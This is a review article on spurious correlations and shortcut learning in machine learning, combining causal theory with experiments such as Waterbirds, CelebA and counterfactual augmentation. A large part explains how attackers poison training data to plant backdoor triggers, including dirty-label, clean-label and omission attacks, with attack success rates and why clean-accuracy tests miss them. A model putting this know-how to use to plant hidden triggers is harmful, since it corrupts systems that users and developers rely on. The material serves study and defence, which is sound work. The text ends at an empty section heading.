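# Spurious causal shortcuts in machine learning models and how attackers plant and exploit them

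## Confounded, coincidental and planted patterns

Most machine learning models learn their rules from examples. A developer collects inputs such as photographs, labels each with the answer the model should give, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't distinguish features that make a label true from features that merely tend to accompany it. A model can therefore score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when the conditions behind the association change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the resulting decision rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world settings.

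Some shortcuts come from how the world is arranged or how people gathered the data, some are accidents of a small sample, and attackers plant others. An attacker who can alter part of the training data can create an association for a model to learn, then use it to steer the model's answers. Software that infers causes from data is open to similar tampering, and so are language models. Telling these patterns apart requires a little causal theory.

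### One thousand photographs

Suppose a developer wants a model that distinguishes cows from camels and has 500 photographs of each. Grass appears behind 450 of the cows and 50 of the camels. The rule "grass means cow, no grass means camel" correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 photographs without using any information about the animal itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning from data gathered under several sets of conditions, used cows and camels in a thought experiment, and they have been a stock example since.

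A structural causal model represents the source of such an association. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* describes computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, which has four parts: external variables U, which depend on factors outside the model; internal variables V; functions F that determine each internal variable; and a probability distribution P(U) over the external variables.

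For the photographs, three equations will do. Let L be the region where the photographer worked, Y the animal and G the background:

- L = dairy region or desert region, with equal probability
- Y = cow if L is the dairy region, camel if L is the desert region
- G = grass with probability 0.9 in the dairy region and 0.1 in the desert region

In the graph G ← L → Y, the region L is a confounder, a common cause that makes the background G and the animal Y correlate although neither affects the other.

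An intervention sets a variable from outside. For example, do(G = grass) represents cutting out every animal and pasting it onto a lawn. This replaces the equation for G and leaves the other two unchanged. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the operation on the graph as removing the arrow pointing into the variable. Of the 500 pictures that happen to show grass, 450 show cows, so P(cow | G = grass) is 90%. Pasting an animal onto a lawn doesn't change which animal it is, so P(cow | do(G = grass)) is 50%, the share of cows among all the pictures. If an editor instead assigns backgrounds by coin toss, the grass rule will be right half the time.

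Nobody has to edit photographs to find this out, provided that someone wrote down the region. Back-door adjustment makes the comparison separately for each value of the confounder and then averages. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) gives the formula:

$$P(Y=y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here X is the background and Z is the region. Every grassy picture from the dairy region shows a cow, and no grassy picture from the desert does. Each region supplies half of the collection, so the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The sum for pictures without grass is also 0.5, because within a region the background carries no information about the animal.

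The formula holds if nothing in Z is an effect of X and Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) calls these back-door paths. The photographs have only one back-door path, which runs through the region.

A feature can also match the label by coincidence, with no common cause. If ten photographs are checked for 10,000 irrelevant features, each present or absent at random with equal probability, a given feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the label on all ten, so about ten features will match it perfectly. Images contain a great many features, so such matches are a practical concern in small collections. Adding more photographs eliminates these chance matches, but adding more from the same two regions would not eliminate the correlation between grass and the label.

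### A mark on ten camels

An attacker could stamp a small mark on ten of the camel pictures and change their labels to "cow". This would change only 1% of the labels, but every marked picture would be labeled "cow", so the mark would predict that label more reliably than grass does. This is the simplest backdoor attack, in which poisoned records tie a trigger, here the mark, to an output the attacker has chosen.

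Recording the region does not remove the association between the mark and the label "cow". All ten marked pictures come from the desert and are labelled "cow", while the other 490 desert pictures are unmarked and labelled "camel", so mark and label coincide exactly within that region. Splitting the data by region strengthens the association, because 500 of the 990 unmarked pictures in the whole collection are labelled "cow" but none of the unmarked desert pictures are. The attacker's decision about which pictures to alter is the common cause of mark and label, and the developer has no record of that decision.

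Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, drew this graph for image classifiers. In their version, the attack B adds triggers to the images X and changes the labels Y, which opens a path X ← B → Y alongside the genuine one from X to Y. They wrote down the adjustment formula, which sums over poisoned and clean records, but did not use it because a defender can hardly detect or measure B. Their defence instead tries to separate the two influences inside the model.

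Their paper also combines two unrelated meanings of "backdoor". In causal inference, a back-door path is a non-causal route along which association flows, and back-door adjustment blocks it. In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a backdoor attack installs one in a model. An attacker who stamps and relabels training examples also opens a back-door path, so both terms can correctly describe the same attack, though the hyphen helps to distinguish them.

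### Three graphs for a planted pattern

When an attacker stamps a mark on training pictures and relabels them, the causal graph is mark ← attacker's choice → label. Researchers call such attacks dirty-label. *Checkerboard* (2026) explains that the wrong labels often make the trigger a strong shortcut in training, but that anyone who looks at the pictures may notice the errors, such as a camel labelled "cow".

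*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a variation in which the attacker falsifies only the labels and leaves every training picture unchanged. Suppose the attacker relabels animal pictures that already contain a certain object, such as a fence. The causal graph is then the chain fence → attacker's choice → label. In the corrupted dataset, the fence is a cause of the recorded label, though not of which animal is in the picture. Once the model is in use, the attacker slightly modifies a picture to include the trigger, in this case a fence, or finds one that already includes it.

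An attacker who expects inspection can leave the labels unchanged and add the trigger only to pictures that really show cows. The label now determines which pictures get the trigger, and there is no third variable between them for a developer to record and hold fixed. However, a model that already recognises the cow gains little from the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, addressed this by altering the pictures that carry the trigger so that they still look plausible but are hard to classify from their content, which makes the trigger easier to learn than the cow.

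An attacker can plant a pattern just by selecting which examples to include, without marking any image or falsifying any label. For example, a pool of 1,800 genuine, correctly labeled photographs might have 450 for each pairing of animal and background, so that grass does not predict the animal. If someone withholds 400 of the cows without grass and 400 of the camels with it, that leaves 450 cows on grass, 50 cows off it, 50 camels on grass and 450 camels off it. This collection is identical to the developer's original one.

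The graph here is animal → kept ← background. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. A path through a collider stays closed until one conditions on the collider or one of its effects (*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, 2023), which is the opposite of the rule for common causes. A training set contains only the records that someone kept, so it is already conditioned on the collider before training begins. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that works only by omitting records. With a small budget of omissions, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against learners whose workings the attacker knew. The attack aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen test example, a much narrower goal than planting a trigger that works on any picture.

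The finished data may not show which causal graph produced them. The counts for the 1,000 photographs are the same whether the photographs came from two regions or somebody selected them from a larger pool, and researchers have explained such backgrounds both ways. *Invariant Risk Minimization* attributes the cow and camel backgrounds to selection bias. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020), which discusses image backgrounds in general, assumes that no collider is involved and concludes that any correlation not due to chance must come from an unobserved confounder. Tampering can be ambiguous in the same way. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists insertion, deletion and modification as the basic ways to poison data, and notes that deleting some records and inserting the same number of new ones amounts to modifying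 them. The ten marked "cows" could therefore be altered records or new ones that replaced deleted records.

The causal structure behind a spurious correlation can affect which repair works. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) warns that a method that handles spurious correlations under one causal structure may not perform well under another.

### How planting differs from ordinary confounding

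Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put the attacker's aims in symbols. The attacker has a budget α, the fraction of the training set open to tampering, which is typically small, for example 1%. Within that budget the attacker chooses which examples to alter and a function τ that adds the trigger. Write S for the clean training set, S* for the poisoned one, S′ for some inputs of interest, and Perf(S → S′) for the performance on S′ of a model trained on S. The attacker wants

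- Perf(S* → τ(S′)) to be large, so that inputs with the trigger get the chosen answer;
- Perf(S* → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′), so that inputs without it get the same treatment as before.

An attacker chooses a planted pattern so that a model will learn it easily and an inspector will overlook it. If the attacker knows what defenders look for, they can choose a different pattern. Confounded patterns, such as grass, arise without anyone choosing them for these purposes.

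Relying on grass also makes a model less accurate in ordinary use. The rule is wrong on all 100 photographs with an unusual background, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. A developer who tests the model on photographs of cows on bare ground will discover the problem. A model that has learned the mark, however, loses almost no accuracy on ordinary photographs, because they do not contain the mark. Testing it on held-out photographs from the original source will therefore not reveal that the model relies on it.

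The attacker chooses when to cause the error and on which picture, by adding the mark. An attacker can also add a natural feature to a picture, which weakens this last contrast. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing any labels. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Even with unaltered ImageNet, an attacker can induce the answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object. They also cite earlier work in which antlers had the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

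The hats differ from the tennis ball only in that someone planted them. Either feature shifts the model's answer when an attacker adds it. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without structural information about the data, no method can detect backdoors in general, and that every existing defence assumes something about the trigger or the clean data. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature present. The hats and tennis ball illustrate this conclusion but do not prove it. The conclusion also applies to a defender who has only the data. A developer who knows where each record came from, or who has an earlier copy of the file, has information about origin that the pixels do not contain.

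### What counts as spurious

Researchers agree better on examples of spurious correlation than on what the phrase means. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, complained that the term has no coherent meaning in standard statistical learning, and tied it to confounding: a spurious association owes to something like a common cause and not to a causal path, direct or indirect. They add a test by intervention. A feature is spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies, or vice versa. (Their experiments put the idea to work by having people rewrite texts so that the label changed and little else did.)

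Grass is spurious by both the definition and the test, and so is the mark on the relabelled camels. The definition and the test give different results for the mark on true cows. Stamping a camel does not make it a cow, so the mark is spurious by the first half of the test, but the label causes the mark and no confounder is involved. The results differ in the same way for coincidences.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's posture, counts a correlation as spurious if it is either coincidental or confounded. Its formal definition is less helpful because it requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one, and that strength should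 not determine whether a correlation is spurious. Planted patterns support this objection. The stamped mark never occurs with the label "camel", so it is predictive of the label, and an attacker would have no use for a trigger that predicted nothing. "Non-predictive" could be read as "non-predictive outside the training data", but then the definition depends on which outside data one has in mind.

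*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines spurious correlations by the task instead. A correlation is spurious if it links the target to a feature irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some of these correlations are world-induced, as when waterbirds really do appear more often over water. Others are sampling-induced, which means they come from distorted data collection. The paper includes data poisoning in this second group and treats the trigger as an adversarial feature added to the inputs. This definition covers every pattern described so far, including the marked true cows and the culled pool, but it makes relevance depend on somebody's intention. As the paper acknowledges, if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own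 features would be spurious.

The same paper points out that many machine learning researchers say "confounder" when they mean the shortcut feature itself. In the causal sense, the region is the confounder and the grass is the shortcut.

Machine learning research has drifted far from the causal definition of spuriousness. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) characterised spuriousness causally. The most common standard was whether a correlation generalises to unseen data (126 papers), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it is harmful (80) and whether a human would use it (53). A paper could fall under several categories. Bell and Wang assigned these by their own reading, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution, but the causal share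 is too small for this to change the overall conclusion.

A pattern can be spurious by one standard and not by another. Bell and Wang's example is the correlation between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, both of which follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to predict with, and calling it a shortcut would be odd. The mark on the ten camels, by contrast, is useless for telling cows from camels outside the poisoned file, but a developer who checks generalisation on ordinary held-out photographs will never see it fail, because none of those photographs contains the mark.

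## Laboratory experiments on which patterns a network learns

Much of the evidence on when models pick up shortcuts comes from experiments in which researchers insert a pattern into the training data. Because they know what the pattern is, they can add it to test images or remove it, and count how often the model's answer changes. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022. The mechanism they investigate appears even in a model with two weights.

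### Two features and two weights

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cow" and a negative total means "camel". The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The true feature x₁ always equals y. The shortcut x₂ is either +5 or −5, and its sign matches y in 90% of cases. The shortcut could represent the grass, which usually fills more of the picture than the animal.

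Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers, step by step, the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}\right)$$

Each step adds to a weight the average of yx times the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. At the start that probability is one half for every photograph. With a step size of 1, the first step is therefore

- ½ × 1 = 0.5 for the true feature
- ½ × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5) = 2.0 for the shortcut

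The shortcut gets four times the weight of a feature that is never wrong, because its larger size outweighs its errors. Where the two features agree, the score for the correct label is now 0.5 + 5 × 2.0 = 10.5. Where they disagree, it is 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, so the model misclassifies every exception with near certainty.

The next steps begin to correct this. The agreeing cases now fit so well that they barely change the weights, and the exceptions raise the true weight by about 0.1 per step and lower the shortcut weight by about 0.5. The true weight rises to 0.6 and then 0.7, while the shortcut weight falls to 1.5 and then 1.0. If the later steps are small enough not to overshoot, the shortcut weight settles at (ln 9)/10, or about 0.22, while the true weight keeps growing. The model classifies every exception correctly once the true weight exceeds five times the shortcut weight.

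As training continues, the shortcut's share of the total weight shrinks toward zero. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier work had proved that gradient descent on this kind of logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction. This direction is the set of weights, scaled to length 1, that makes the score of the lowest-scoring training example as high as possible. Here that score is w₁ − 5|w₂|, which is highest at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. A small linear model therefore drops the shortcut here if it trains long enough, but keeps it if training stops early.

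### Waterbirds and memorised exceptions

Large networks only partly follow this account. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard demonstration, the Waterbirds dataset, which was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

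The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, starting from a version pretrained on ImageNet. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the rare groups hardly affect it. A network trained for only one pass scored 6.7% on its worst group. More training reduced the reliance on backgrounds, as in the two-weight example, but much of it remained after the network had fitted every exception in the training set.

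The network probably got the exceptions right by memorising them. The two-weight example can show how if each of 1,000 photographs also has a private feature, which is non-zero only for that photograph and stands in for the incidental pixel values that make a picture unique. Let the size of this feature be √1,000, or about 32. Finding the maximum-margin solution is equivalent to finding the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training photograph a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Those weights are now 5/18 for the true feature and 1/9 for the shortcut, plus small weights on the private features.

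The two shared features give an ordinary photograph a score of 5/18 + 5/9 = 15/18 and an exception a score of 5/18 − 5/9 = −5/18. The private features raise both scores to 1, so the model classifies all 1,000 training photographs correctly. A new photograph has a private feature that the model has never seen and gives no weight to, so a new exception scores −5/18 and is misclassified. If the private features had size 1 instead, memorising would require large weights, and the solution would rely almost entirely on the true feature.

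Sagawa and colleagues analysed a similar setup in 2020, with a noisy true feature and a clean shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions to it, while one that uses the true feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples. The squared size of a model's weights grows with the number of examples it memorises, so when exceptions are rare, the model with the smallest weights uses the shortcut. In an extreme case, with no more than one exception in 2,001 examples, they proved that a large enough model errs on at least two-thirds of its worst group, while a model with no private features can keep that error under a quarter.

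Their experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, support this. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was gender, since few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the widest ones exceeded 60%, although their average error was lower. The researchers had already given the rare groups more weight in training. Reweighting fails in a large model because a model that fits every example exactly ends up at the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weighting.

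Discarding most of the common examples worked better. Training a large network on 3.4% of the CelebA data, split into equal groups, reduced its worst-group error to 15.1%. This is good evidence for the memorisation account, which predicts that a network can use the true feature with less memorisation when there are fewer common examples.

In later theoretical work, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures a regression model's reliance on the background as the covariance between the label and the model's output for an input that keeps the background but not the object. It proves a trade-off between this reliance and the error on new data from the same source. Using the background can therefore improve such a model's score on ordinary tests, as long as the background still predicts the label.

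### Simple features, and what the last layer hides

The size of 5 in the example stood for whatever makes a feature easy to learn. Neural networks learn simple features more easily, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, then scrambled one kind of feature at a time in the test data. The networks still performed perfectly with the complex features scrambled, but scrambling only the simplest feature reduced their performance to the level of guessing. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

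In these data, the simple feature matched the label in every training example, so relying on it caused no training errors. The data were also largely artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supplied one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

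A network that ignores a feature in its answers may still have learned it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them twice, on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
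|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. It did badly when the background and bird conflicted, but when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network in the top row.

Like the logistic regression above, the last layer of such a network gives a weight to each feature that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with one fitted on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains on two text datasets were smaller, about 9 and 15 percentage points. Since a new last layer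 can only reweight what the earlier layers provide, those layers must already have captured much of the information about the birds.

Some of the network's ability to recognize birds may have come from earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many pictures of them. To check, the researchers trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was an easy pattern, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was something harder to tell apart, such as a coat or a dress. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier fitted to their internal features could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed clothes or other digits, but not reliably when it showed cars and trucks, the hardest pair. When the halves disagreed in 1% of the training images, the new classifier came close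 to the best achievable accuracy on all three kinds of image. So a few exceptions may be enough for a network to learn the true feature, even if they're too few to make it rely on that feature.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) later tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores individual neurons by how much they depend on the shortcut. It finds that networks only partly separate shortcut features from others, and that the degree of separation depends on the architecture. Reweighting is less precise if the same neuron responds to both bird and water.

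The method also needs a set of images in which the shortcut fails, and assembling one requires knowing the shortcut. A developer who suspects that the model relies on backgrounds can do this, but would not know which images to collect for an attacker's unknown mark.

### One to three images

In Waterbirds, the shortcut appears in most of the training data. An attacker usually controls very little of the training data, so it matters whether a rare pattern can still have an effect. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested this on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They inserted an artificial pattern into some training images of a single class and left all labels correct, like an attacker who marks only images that really show cows. They altered between 0 and 5,000 of the 60,000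 images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 1,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

The researchers tested seven patterns. Three were small shapes, three were random noise over the whole image, ranging from faint to strong, and one imitated the digit 1 and was added to images of 0. To score a network's reliance on a pattern, they added the pattern to the test images and measured the share for which the network's probability for the chosen class rose by more than 0.1. They did this for five networks with different random starting points and compared the score with that of networks trained on unaltered data, because strong noise disturbs even a network that was not trained on it.

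The score for the strongest noise pattern rose markedly once one to three training images contained it. Networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small ones. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the pattern even though training shifted the images at random, which moved the pattern around. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, and for the digits it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% in all the models.

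The logistic regression helps explain how a model can learn a pattern that appears in only three of 60,000 images. The pattern's weight rises very slightly at each step, but no training image contradicts the pattern, so nothing lowers the weight again. Yang and colleagues analysed a linear model and found that the effect jumps almost as soon as the share of patterned examples rises above zero, provided that the pattern is strong compared with the usual variation in the same part of the input. A square in the corner of a handwritten digit image meets this condition because that corner is nearly always blank.

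Artificial squares and noise may well be easier to learn than anything in a real photograph, so the team ran a second test on photographs with labelled contexts such as autumn, rock or water. They removed every training image with a given context, then put a few back, all from one class, for example aeroplanes in autumn. They counted how many autumn pictures of other things the network classified as aeroplanes. Putting back ten images had a significant effect in five of nine trials. Natural contexts can thus work as rare shortcuts, though less reliably than the strongest artificial pattern.

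They also found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare patterns more easily, and noted that this runs counter to the 2020 result on network size. The two findings may be compatible, because the larger network in Waterbirds gains by memorising exceptions to a common shortcut, which it cannot do when a rare pattern has no exceptions. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

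Penalising large weights and adding noise to the inputs, two standard ways of restraining a network, reduced the reliance on rare patterns, but neither removed it entirely.

### Rewriting the data

Removing a shortcut from the data is another way to find out whether a model was using it. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that negative reviews became positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others inserted sarcasm or swapped adjectives. Details irrelevant to the verdict, such as the genre, stayed the same while the label flipped, so they no longer predicted the label when the original and revised reviews were combined.

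A linear model trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80% on other originals and 51%, no better than guessing, on revised ones. It had given high weights to words like "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative). After training on originals and revisions together, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revised reviews. BERT, a language model from 2018 that had already learned from a large body of text, dropped much less when trained only on originals, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on the combined data also gave better results than training on the same number of original reviews in nearly all tests on product reviews, tweets and restaurant reviews.

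This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy on data from a new source, because each revised review differs from its original in a few known places. The revisions are also expensive, costing $10,778 for this study and a similar one on pairs of sentences. Cheaper automatic methods exist for some tasks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes one that swaps a named entity for another of the same type, which partly removes the link between the surrounding words and the label.

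The second task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding revised examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explain one reason such data can be ineffective. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker turns "the two children are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb differs between the two examples, so the number of children appears irrelevant to the label. But changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction, and a model that has learned to ignore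 numbers will miss it.

In a linear model, revision provably removes the shortcut completely if the workers edit every feature that truly matters. If they edit only some of these features, the unedited ones become indistinguishable from shortcuts. Under simplifying assumptions, partial revision is worse than none when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the true signal.

Their experiments show the same pattern. A model trained on 1,400 examples of revisions that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on revisions involving negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 69.3% on the negation revisions. Training on all kinds of revision together improved results on a different collection of sentence pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. The workers often created contradictions by adding "not", so negation words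 became an even stronger shortcut for predicting "contradiction" than before, and models trained on the revisions did worse on sentences where that rule fails.

An algorithm can edit training images automatically. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds. They then changed each training image as little as possible to make the classifier switch its answer to a target class, penalizing changes that looked unlike real members of that class. A second network learned from the altered images, with the target classes as labels. Depending on how the researchers chose the targets, either about half or all of these labels were wrong for the bird shown. On unaltered test images with correct labels, the second network still scored 86.5% overall and 76.1% on the worst-performing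 group, compared with 87.6% and 65.0% for ordinary training.

The title overstates the result, because an 11-point gain reduces a spurious correlation without removing it. On a second dataset, of big and small dogs, the method did not beat ordinary training. The baseline also varies between papers. Three of them report worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 74.9% and 65.0% for ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, so the improved figure from 2025 is about what Kirichenko and colleagues obtained without any remedy.

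The description of the method is also inconsistent. The target class is defined as different from the true one, but targets are also described as random, so that the original image carries no information about its new label. With only two classes, both cannot be true. If the target is always the other class, the original bird and background still predict the label, in reverse. The result is interesting because the method needs no list of which images are exceptions, but the experiment needs to be repeated with a clear rule for assigning labels.

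### Policies that copy a driver

A shortcut can be much more harmful in a model that drives a car than in one that classifies photographs, because the driving model's actions affect what it sees next. In imitation learning, a model called a policy learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose the recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" agrees with the recordings almost perfectly. But on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that follows this rule never starts braking. A policy that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to use the road ahead.

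De Haan and colleagues named this problem "causal misidentification" in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their remedy was to train policies for many possible causal graphs at once, then let the system act and keep the graph that worked. The number of graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the remedy soon becomes impractical. They reported signs of the problem in natural settings, but tested the remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) says they added a misleading variable to what the policy observed.

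The 2020 paper covers a common special case, in which the policy is given the last few moments as input and can infer what the expert just did. Experts mostly continue what they are doing, so copying the previous action fits the recordings well. The policy then fails to change course when the expert would.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) measured how much the extra information hurt performance in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and steering a robot arm. A policy given every observation did poorly. A policy did well when the researchers removed the misleading observations by hand, and nearly as well when their automatic method chose what to remove. The method varies the starting state of each run and uses the results to find the misleading observations. Setting the starting state is an intervention in the sense of do(X = x), which is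 easy in a simulator but harder with a car in traffic.

Newer work still treats the problem as open. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl and still succeed in every training run. *GABRIL* (2025) adds data on where the human was looking, which the recordings lack, and trains the policy to attend to the same places. Combining GABRIL with OREO, an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training, gave better results than OREO alone.

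## Poisoning experiments that plant a false cause in training data

Security researchers also insert patterns into training data, but they choose the pattern, the labels and the number of altered records as an attacker would. Most of their experiments target classifiers and language models.

As Khaddaj and colleagues use the term, an attacker with a 1% budget can apply the trigger function to up to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attack success rate measures whether the trigger then works, and accuracy on clean inputs measures whether the model otherwise behaves as before.

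### Changed labels and true labels

The trigger function can stamp a mark and either change the label or leave the correct one in place. The logistic regression with two weights shows why keeping the correct label makes the attack harder. In that model, each example changes a weight in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the label that the example doesn't carry. Suppose the model already gives the right animal a probability of 99%, based on the animal alone. A marked camel relabelled "cow" then raises the mark's weight in proportion to 0.99, the probability that the model gives to "camel". A marked picture that really shows a cow raises it in proportion to only 0.01, because the model already gives "cow" a probability of 99%.

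Clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct, therefore needs more examples or harder pictures. If the attacker alters a cow picture until the model is undecided, the push rises to 0.5. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry altered their marked pictures for this reason.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10 that allow a comparison. Their triggers were small marks, such as a black square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner. Without any defence, the attack success rates were:

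| Construction | 1.5% of images altered | 5% altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels (two attacks at each level) | 87.9% and 50.5% | 96.4% and 99.2% | not tested |
| True labels, pictures made hard to classify | 15.7% | 58.6% | not tested |
| True labels, pictures changed only by the mark | not tested | 26.1% | 50.6% |

Accuracy on clean test images was between 86.2% and 87.1% in all eight cases. A developer who checked only that figure could not tell the strongest attack from the weakest.

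### Data that teach only the wrong pattern

A planted pattern can also make data useless for training. Suppose a photographer wants to publish her pictures without letting anyone train a classifier on them. She adds one faint pattern to every picture of a cow and another to every picture of a camel, so that the pattern always matches the label. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples.

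The two-weight model can represent this if x₂ now measures the pattern. In ordinary pictures, x₂ is +1 or −1 at random, regardless of the animal. The photographer adds 5 to it for a cow and subtracts 5 for a camel. A pattern this strong for a model can still be faint to the eye if it is spread thinly over many pixels. The first training step gives the true feature a weight of 0.5 and the pattern a weight of 2.5. Every training picture then scores at least 0.5 + 4 × 2.5 = 10.5 for its correct label, so the model gives that label a probability close to 1 and the weights almost stop changing.

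In a new picture without the added pattern, the true feature contributes 0.5 toward the correct label, and the chance variation contributes 2.5 for or against it. The model is therefore wrong half the time. Longer training doesn't help, because the maximum-margin solution still gives the pattern four times the weight of the true feature.

A backdoor attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same, whereas the photographer wants it to collapse. She also has to alter nearly every picture, because if the developer adds a few ordinary ones in which the chance variation suggests the wrong label, the maximum-margin solution in this small model puts all its weight on the true feature. A larger network might memorise those pictures instead, as networks apparently did with the exceptions in Waterbirds.

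### Why a trigger can pass for a natural feature

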